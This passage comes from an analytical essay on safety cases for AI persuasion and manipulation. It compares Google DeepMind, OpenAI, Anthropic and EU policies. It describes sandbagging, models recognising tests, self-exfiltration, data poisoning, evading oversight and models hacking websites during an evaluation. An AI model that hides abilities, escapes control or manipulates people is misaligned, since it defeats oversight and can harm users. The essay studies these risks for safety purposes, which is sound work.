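Sandbagging, where a model hides an ability from testers, affects both kinds of test, but Dassanayake and colleagues point out that it is itself a form of manipulation. The models most able to manipulate people may therefore be the most likely to fake a failure. One check is to add random noise to a model's parameters. A weak model should get steadily worse as the noise increases, while one that is holding back may improve at first. However, each level of noise would need its own participants.

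In 2024 Anthropic trained a model to sandbag, or hide its abilities, which cut its score on a test of dangerous abilities to 36.1% of normal. Further safety training brought the score back to 95.6% of normal, but the researchers had created the sandbagging themselves, so they knew what to look for. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a model that spots a test won't necessarily cheat. Test recognition is less of a concern for Parley's developer, since weaker models are generally worse at it.

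### Claims limited to a setting

The most promising reply is to claim less. The standard inability argument from Clymer and colleagues covers any realistic setting. The sketch in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) assumes widespread use, with many people free to talk to the system about anything. Both are bad starting points for a claim about influence. A developer could instead restrict the claim to a setting where the model has few ways to influence anyone:

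- **No free text.** The model chooses from a fixed list of labels or replies, all of which people have read in advance.
- **No memory.** Each session starts from nothing, so the model can't build on what it learned about someone last week.
- **Few users.** The developer knows who they are and how often they use the model.

If only 200 people each use a model once, a success rate below 0.1% means fewer than 0.2 expected successes. If the model made an attempt on each person every working day for a year, up to 44 of them might give in, so the claim holds only if the number of sessions is limited as well as the number of people. The developer could also test the model on a large share of the actual users, which would remove the doubt about whether paid volunteers resemble them.

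These limits still leave a model some influence. In the experiment by Slater and colleagues, GPT-5 created beliefs without speaking to anyone, by controlling what the characters saw. A model that sorts intelligence reports into "urgent" and "routine" writes no arguments, but it could hide a crucial warning from a general by labelling it routine. The developer would have to test for that separately, but such a test is much easier than a test of conversation because researchers can check the labels against the reports without involving the general.

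A limited claim also stops applying when the setting changes. If someone gives the model a text box, or an employee copies it and runs it elsewhere, the evidence no longer covers what the model can do. A company that sells a sorting tool can accept that limit, but Parley's developer can't accept it.

### Acts that cost more and more

Researchers can't test the terrible act, but they can test a series of acts that lead some way towards it. Akbulut and colleagues already used two steps, a commitment in principle and then a small payment. A longer series might ask people to

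1. sign a petition;
2. give away £1 of a bonus;
3. give £20 of their own money;
4. spend a Saturday on something tedious;
5. break a minor rule, such as passing on a code that they had promised to keep private.

Suppose a model succeeds with 40% of people at the first step, and the success rate at each later step is a fifth of the rate at the step before. The rate at the fifth step is then about 0.06%, and a developer might argue that the rate for murder must be far lower still. These figures are invented, but a drop this steep and regular would be useful evidence.

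Extending the line very far would be risky, though, because the petition experiments suggest that success at one kind of step may not predict success at another. The series also depends on people knowing what they are doing. Someone who believes they are helping to test a detector for nerve gas may think they are at step four.

### Simulated people

If language models could stand in for human subjects, researchers could run millions of trials, include lonely and resentful people, and let a simulated biologist release a pathogen. This would solve both the ethical problem and the sample size problem, but only if simulated people responded like real ones.

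So far, simulated people often don't respond as real people do. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared models with the particular people they were meant to imitate. None of the models could reproduce those people's starting opinions. Some matched how those people changed their minds, but only when given the real starting opinions. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) repeated a simulated experiment with real people and found a large discrepancy. Among other things, the real people tended to settle for good-enough answers. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) adds that such simulated experiments can be confounded, so a difference between two simulated groups may not come from what the researchers changed.

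Testing a model's persuasion only on a simulated, fully rational target could badly mislead a developer. Moore and colleagues found that o3 persuaded 51% of its human targets. They then worked out what their fully rational program would have chosen after reading the same facts from those conversations, and it would have chosen the outcome o3 was arguing for 2% of the time. A developer who had tested only on the program would have judged the model nearly harmless.

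Simulated people are more useful for elicitation. A developer could train Parley against millions of them, keep the most persuasive versions, and try only those on real volunteers. This would require fewer volunteers, although some versions would probably have learned tricks that work only on other models.

### Monitoring after release

Real users include the susceptible and the well-placed people whom experiments miss, so a developer can learn from monitoring use after release. Goemans and colleagues give monitoring a similar role in their argument about hacking. They think developers can list and test familiar kinds of attack but can't list new ones in advance. Developers therefore have to watch for new attacks, revise the safety case when one appears, and be ready to take the model offline quickly.

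A gradual release would make this safer. If a million people used Parley for a year and it led none of them to do serious harm, the earlier formula would put the true rate below about 4.6 in a million per year, with 99% confidence. That limit is far lower than any experiment could establish. It holds only if the developer would have noticed every case, and someone who copies secret files because of a private conversation is unlikely to report it. The limit also wouldn't apply to a Parley that was trying to cause harm.

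Monitoring also comes too late for some harms. Goemans and colleagues warn that damage may happen faster than anyone can respond, that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. Users who are attached to a model may also resist its withdrawal, as GPT-4o's users did.

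## How developers and regulators treat influence over people

Companies release models, and governments regulate them, without waiting for better tests of persuasion and manipulation. Google DeepMind has set a danger threshold for manipulation, while OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks in 2025. Anthropic's risk reports treat influence mainly as something a misaligned model might do inside an organisation. The European Union's code of practice calls for companies to assess manipulation as a separate risk.

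### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. To find them, the company traces the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and works out the smallest set of abilities that would be enough. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. In version 3.1, from April 2026, a model reaches that level if

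- it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" over the course of its interactions with people;
- it can do this in "identified high stakes contexts";
- the likely result is extra expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

The company calls this level exploratory and warns that it may change a lot, because research on manipulation as a severe risk is new. The word "systematically" is hard to apply to the cases that matter most to an inability argument, such as a model that fails to persuade almost everyone but could cause severe harm by winning over one biologist in a million conversations.

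In Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a Google DeepMind representative said that the company had developed new tests with human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) described the method the following March and also mentioned the new threshold. In this work, by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more on investment and public policy than on health. The framework gives no test score at which a model would cross the threshold. Choosing one would be hard because the participants risked only small bonuses, while the threshold concerns severe harm.

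If a model reaches none of the levels, Google DeepMind treats its risk as acceptable because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm. This is an inability argument, and because manipulation has its own level, the company can't complete it with tests of technical skills alone. To that extent, Google DeepMind agrees with those who think influence is a gap in the usual argument.

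But the manipulation level covers only misuse, which the company defines as threat actors using a model's abilities to cause harm. A different part of the framework covers misaligned systems that manipulate people for their own purposes. There the company asks whether a model understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that nobody can rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Below that point, the framework assumes the model can't do serious harm through misalignment, whether or not it is persuasive.

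That assumption is close to the view that the social route needs abilities developers already test for. The assumption is reasonable for a system that has to deceive an AI company's staff for several months, but less so for Parley, the invented chatbot that can only talk. Parley could encourage a resentful user without knowing anything about how the company monitors it.

The framework also recommends how securely companies should protect a model's weights. The recommended security for manipulation is no stricter than for hacking or biological weapons, partly because Google DeepMind expects the harm to develop more slowly and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. This reasoning makes more sense for propaganda, which journalists and rival campaigns can answer, than for a private conversation that leads an officer to give a terrible order.

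Version 3.1 introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and misalignment, but not manipulation. The company therefore has no formal category for a model that could cause significant but not severe harm through manipulation.

### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

OpenAI started from nearly the opposite position. In December 2023, two months after Sam Altman predicted superhuman persuasion, the company published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, with persuasion as one of four tracked risks. A model at the highest risk level could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, which is close to the ability that would let Parley cause a catastrophe.

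In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o as barely medium for persuasion. The model's text was no more persuasive overall than text written by people, although it was more persuasive in three of 12 comparisons. OpenAI also rated its next major model, o1, as medium. Under its rules at the time, the company could not release a model that was still rated high after safeguards, so a high persuasion rating could in principle have stopped a release.

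In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework. The new version tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if the harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The company said it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

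A pathogen released by a biologist whom a model had persuaded would meet the new criteria for severity and irreversibility as easily as one released by someone who had used the model for technical help. The two cases differ mostly in how easily a developer can measure the model's contribution. A gradual shift in public opinion fits the criteria badly, because it is neither immediate nor clearly irreversible, and nobody knows how to measure its worst effects. Someone who thinks of persuasion mainly as propaganda could therefore reasonably leave it out. But if developers leave out risks because they are hard to measure, their safety cases will look more complete than they are, especially for the risks they understand least.

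The replacement measures also can't support an argument that a model is unable to cause serious harm. The Model Spec concerns what a model tends to do, the campaigning ban restricts customers, and investigations target people who break the rules. All three could make serious harm less likely without making the model less able to cause it. They would do little about a misaligned model that was persuading people for its own ends, because no customer would be breaking a rule.

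OpenAI's choice fits best with the view that AI influence is too weak or too slow to matter much for catastrophes, though the company did not claim its models were poor persuaders. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules, so the April 2025 criteria may not last.

### Anthropic's eight pathways

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 covers three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Influence over people comes into the first, which concerns a model that misuses powerful access inside an organisation. The company lists eight pathways to serious harm:

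1. holding back effort across safety research;
2. undermining particular pieces of safety research;
3. hiding flaws in code to help later misaligned models;
4. poisoning the data that will train later models;
5. copying itself out of the company and operating independently;
6. running inside the company without authorisation;
7. undermining research at other large AI developers;
8. undermining decisions within major governments.

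The last pathway could cover an adviser that gives a head of government a false picture of events. A model could also use manipulation in several of the other pathways, for example by talking an engineer out of checking code. The list does not include a public chatbot that talks a user into doing something terrible.

Anthropic's argument about use outside the company also barely applies to such a chatbot. The company considers outside use less risky because it expects that use to be lower in volume and more cautious than use by its own staff. That may be true of agents doing technical work with access to important systems. But the risk from influence depends on how many people talk to the model and who they are, and far more people use Claude outside Anthropic than inside it.

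The most important of the report's eight main claims is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, which would let them deliberately get around the company's oversight without leaving evidence. Much of the rest of the report's argument depends on the models not being badly misaligned, and on staff noticing and stopping them if they were. None of the eight claims is that the models are poor persuaders. If the claims are right, even a highly persuasive model could be safe, because it wouldn't try to cause a catastrophe or would be caught and stopped if it did.

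One supporting argument does rely on the models' lack of ability. Anthropic thinks a current model, even if misaligned, couldn't cause a catastrophe through any of the eight pathways because it would have to get too many things right. This is plausible for most of the pathways, but undermining a government's decisions might take fewer steps if officials already trusted the model, as in the earlier infrastructure bill story.

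In the February 2026 report, Anthropic came very close to the view that a model with weak technical skills can't cause serious harm by influencing people. It said it would consider harm from sabotage very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical tasks and people were heavily involved in reviewing and reworking everything the models produced. Parley easily meets the first condition. The second is reassuring when an engineer checks a model's code, but in a conversation, more human involvement could give the model more opportunities to persuade people.

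### An inconclusive test

Anthropic tests some kinds of influence but reports the results separately from its tests for catastrophic risk. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, describes a test of whether the model could run an influence campaign by itself. The company tested a variant without the usual safeguards, which is the right choice for measuring ability.

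The variant scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test seemed to be saturated, meaning it had become so easy that it could no longer distinguish a strong model from a dangerous one.

Both reasons are good, and the score might overstate or understate what the model could do. But a developer making an inability argument has the burden of proof. An inconclusive test might justify not calling a model dangerous, but it doesn't show that the model is unable to manipulate people. Anthropic's case for releasing the model relies mostly on alignment and safeguards and doesn't depend on showing inability.

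A test of influence campaigns also leaves out private conversations. Gaining one person's trust takes different skills from the organisation needed to run many accounts and post steadily.

### Whether eight pathways are enough

Anthropic also has to show that the eight pathways cover nearly all the risk. Its August report divides the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment into three parts:

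$$R = R_{\text{listed}} + R_{\text{unlisted}} + R_{\text{engineered}}$$

The first part is harm that accidental misalignment causes through the eight pathways. The second is harm that it causes through any other pathway, and the third is harm from misalignment that someone deliberately built into a model. For each kind of misalignment in the first part, Anthropic multiplies the probability that it occurs by the expected harm if it does, and by the share of that harm that nobody prevents.

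The equation is true by definition, but it shows where the missing cases go. If a misaligned Parley persuaded a biologist to release a pathogen, the harm would belong in the second part. The company claims in the report that this part is small, under a heading stating that its threat modelling is sufficient. It supports the claim mostly by saying that it thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to a catastrophe and these were the possibilities it found.

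In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi finds the list useful but rejects this claim. He draws on the standard machine learning practice of testing a model on examples kept out of its training. If a company lists eight dangers and then explains how it has handled them, that is little evidence that it could handle a ninth. The list would be better evidence if the company had prepared its defences first and then checked them against dangers it hadn't thought of.

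Anthropic's own list of pathways has varied. A pilot report by Anthropic (2025) had nine, and the February 2026 report had eight. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for a single model, had six and no separate pathway for governments. The August report went back to eight. Some of these changes may only reflect how the company grouped similar dangers, and the three earlier documents each had a section for other pathways. Still, the list has changed often enough that it is probably not final.

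There is a better way to estimate how much a list leaves out. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of a second catch already have marks. Two teams could list pathways without consulting each other. If one team finds *a* pathways, the other finds *b*, and *c* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{ab}{c}$$

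Suppose one team finds eight pathways, the other finds nine, and six are on both lists. The estimated total is 12, and the teams have found 11 between them, so they have probably missed about one. If only three are on both lists, the estimated total is 24 and the teams have found 14, so they have probably missed about ten. Teams with similar training tend to think of the same dangers, which makes the estimate too low, so a team of hackers and a team of people who study cults would be a better pair than two teams of engineers. The method also doesn't measure how dangerous each pathway is.

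Outside reviewers could do some of this work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers external review of risk reports, but according to thezvi, the trust that could request a review of the August report hadn't done so.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. thezvi points out that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a review prompted by events at OpenAI. Investigators can search the computer records that hacking leaves, but if a model slowly changed someone's mind in conversation, the transcript probably wouldn't look like an attack.

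No developer can prove that its list of dangers is complete, and Anthropic is unusually open in stating its assumption of completeness as a claim that others can dispute. But the omission of influence over people is easier to spot than the omission of an unknown danger, because researchers described this danger years ago.

### The European code of practice

The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

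The Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets can be large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. Because it includes these decision-makers, the Code's description is closer than Google DeepMind's to the targeted high-stakes persuasion that worries Balesni and colleagues. A head of government clearly counts as one, but whether a biologist does depends on how broadly a regulator reads "high-stakes decisions".

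For each of the four risks, a company has to

- describe realistic scenarios in which the model could lead to the harm;
- gather evidence, including tests of the model with a serious effort at elicitation;
- define tiers of risk and decide, with a margin for error, whether the model's risk is acceptable;
- reduce the risk if it isn't;
- explain all this in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

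A company that signs the Code can still argue that its model is unable to manipulate people, but it has to support that argument with separate evidence about manipulation, not with good results on hacking and biology. This requirement fits the view that influence over people defeats the usual claim that a model without technical skills can't cause serious harm. However, the Code doesn't prescribe a test or success rate, so a company could rely on tests with simulated people until regulators or other experts objected.

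The Code seems to have affected what companies test. Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with the Code and California's law on frontier AI. When it announced that framework in response to the Californian law, it listed hacking, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation. The European requirement therefore probably helps explain why the company now has a threshold for harmful manipulation. Another developer's framework, collected by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers the same four main risks as the Code and includes estimates of when the developer's models might reach higher tiers.

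The Code's main weakness for a model like Parley is its scope. The safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", and the AI Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A common estimate of training compute is six calculations for each parameter and each token of training text. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives

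$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

or about a fourteenth of the limit. Yet this is the small model that matched a version of GPT-4o at political persuasion when a reward model chose its replies. The European Commission can also designate smaller models as having systemic risk, partly on the basis of how many users they have, so it could bring in a very popular companion chatbot. Until it did, the company behind Parley would have no duty under this part of the law to test the chatbot's influence.

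### The case that falls between the documents

The table applies the four documents to three situations, on a plain reading of each.

| Situation | Google DeepMind | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, August 2026 | European code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A propagandist uses a model to sway millions of voters | Covered if the harm would be severe | Left to other policies | Outside the three main threats | Covered |
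| A misaligned model misleads a government that relies on it | Covered through stealth and awareness of its situation | Not tracked as persuasion | One of the eight pathways | Covered |
| A companion chatbot that nobody is directing encourages a biologist to make a pathogen | Not clearly covered | Not tracked as persuasion | Not among the pathways | Unclear |

The case of the chatbot and the biologist is hard to classify because the documents mostly sort dangers by who intends the harm. A chatbot that agrees with whatever a resentful person says may have no aim, and the person may not form a clear one until the conversations have gone on for some time.

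Google DeepMind could cover this case by applying its manipulation level to any severe harm that results from a model's influence, even if nobody is misusing the model. The wording would be easy to change, but the company would then need evidence about how its models can affect the few users who are both easily influenced and able to do great harm. Its current tests don't provide that evidence because they measure average effects on paid volunteers.
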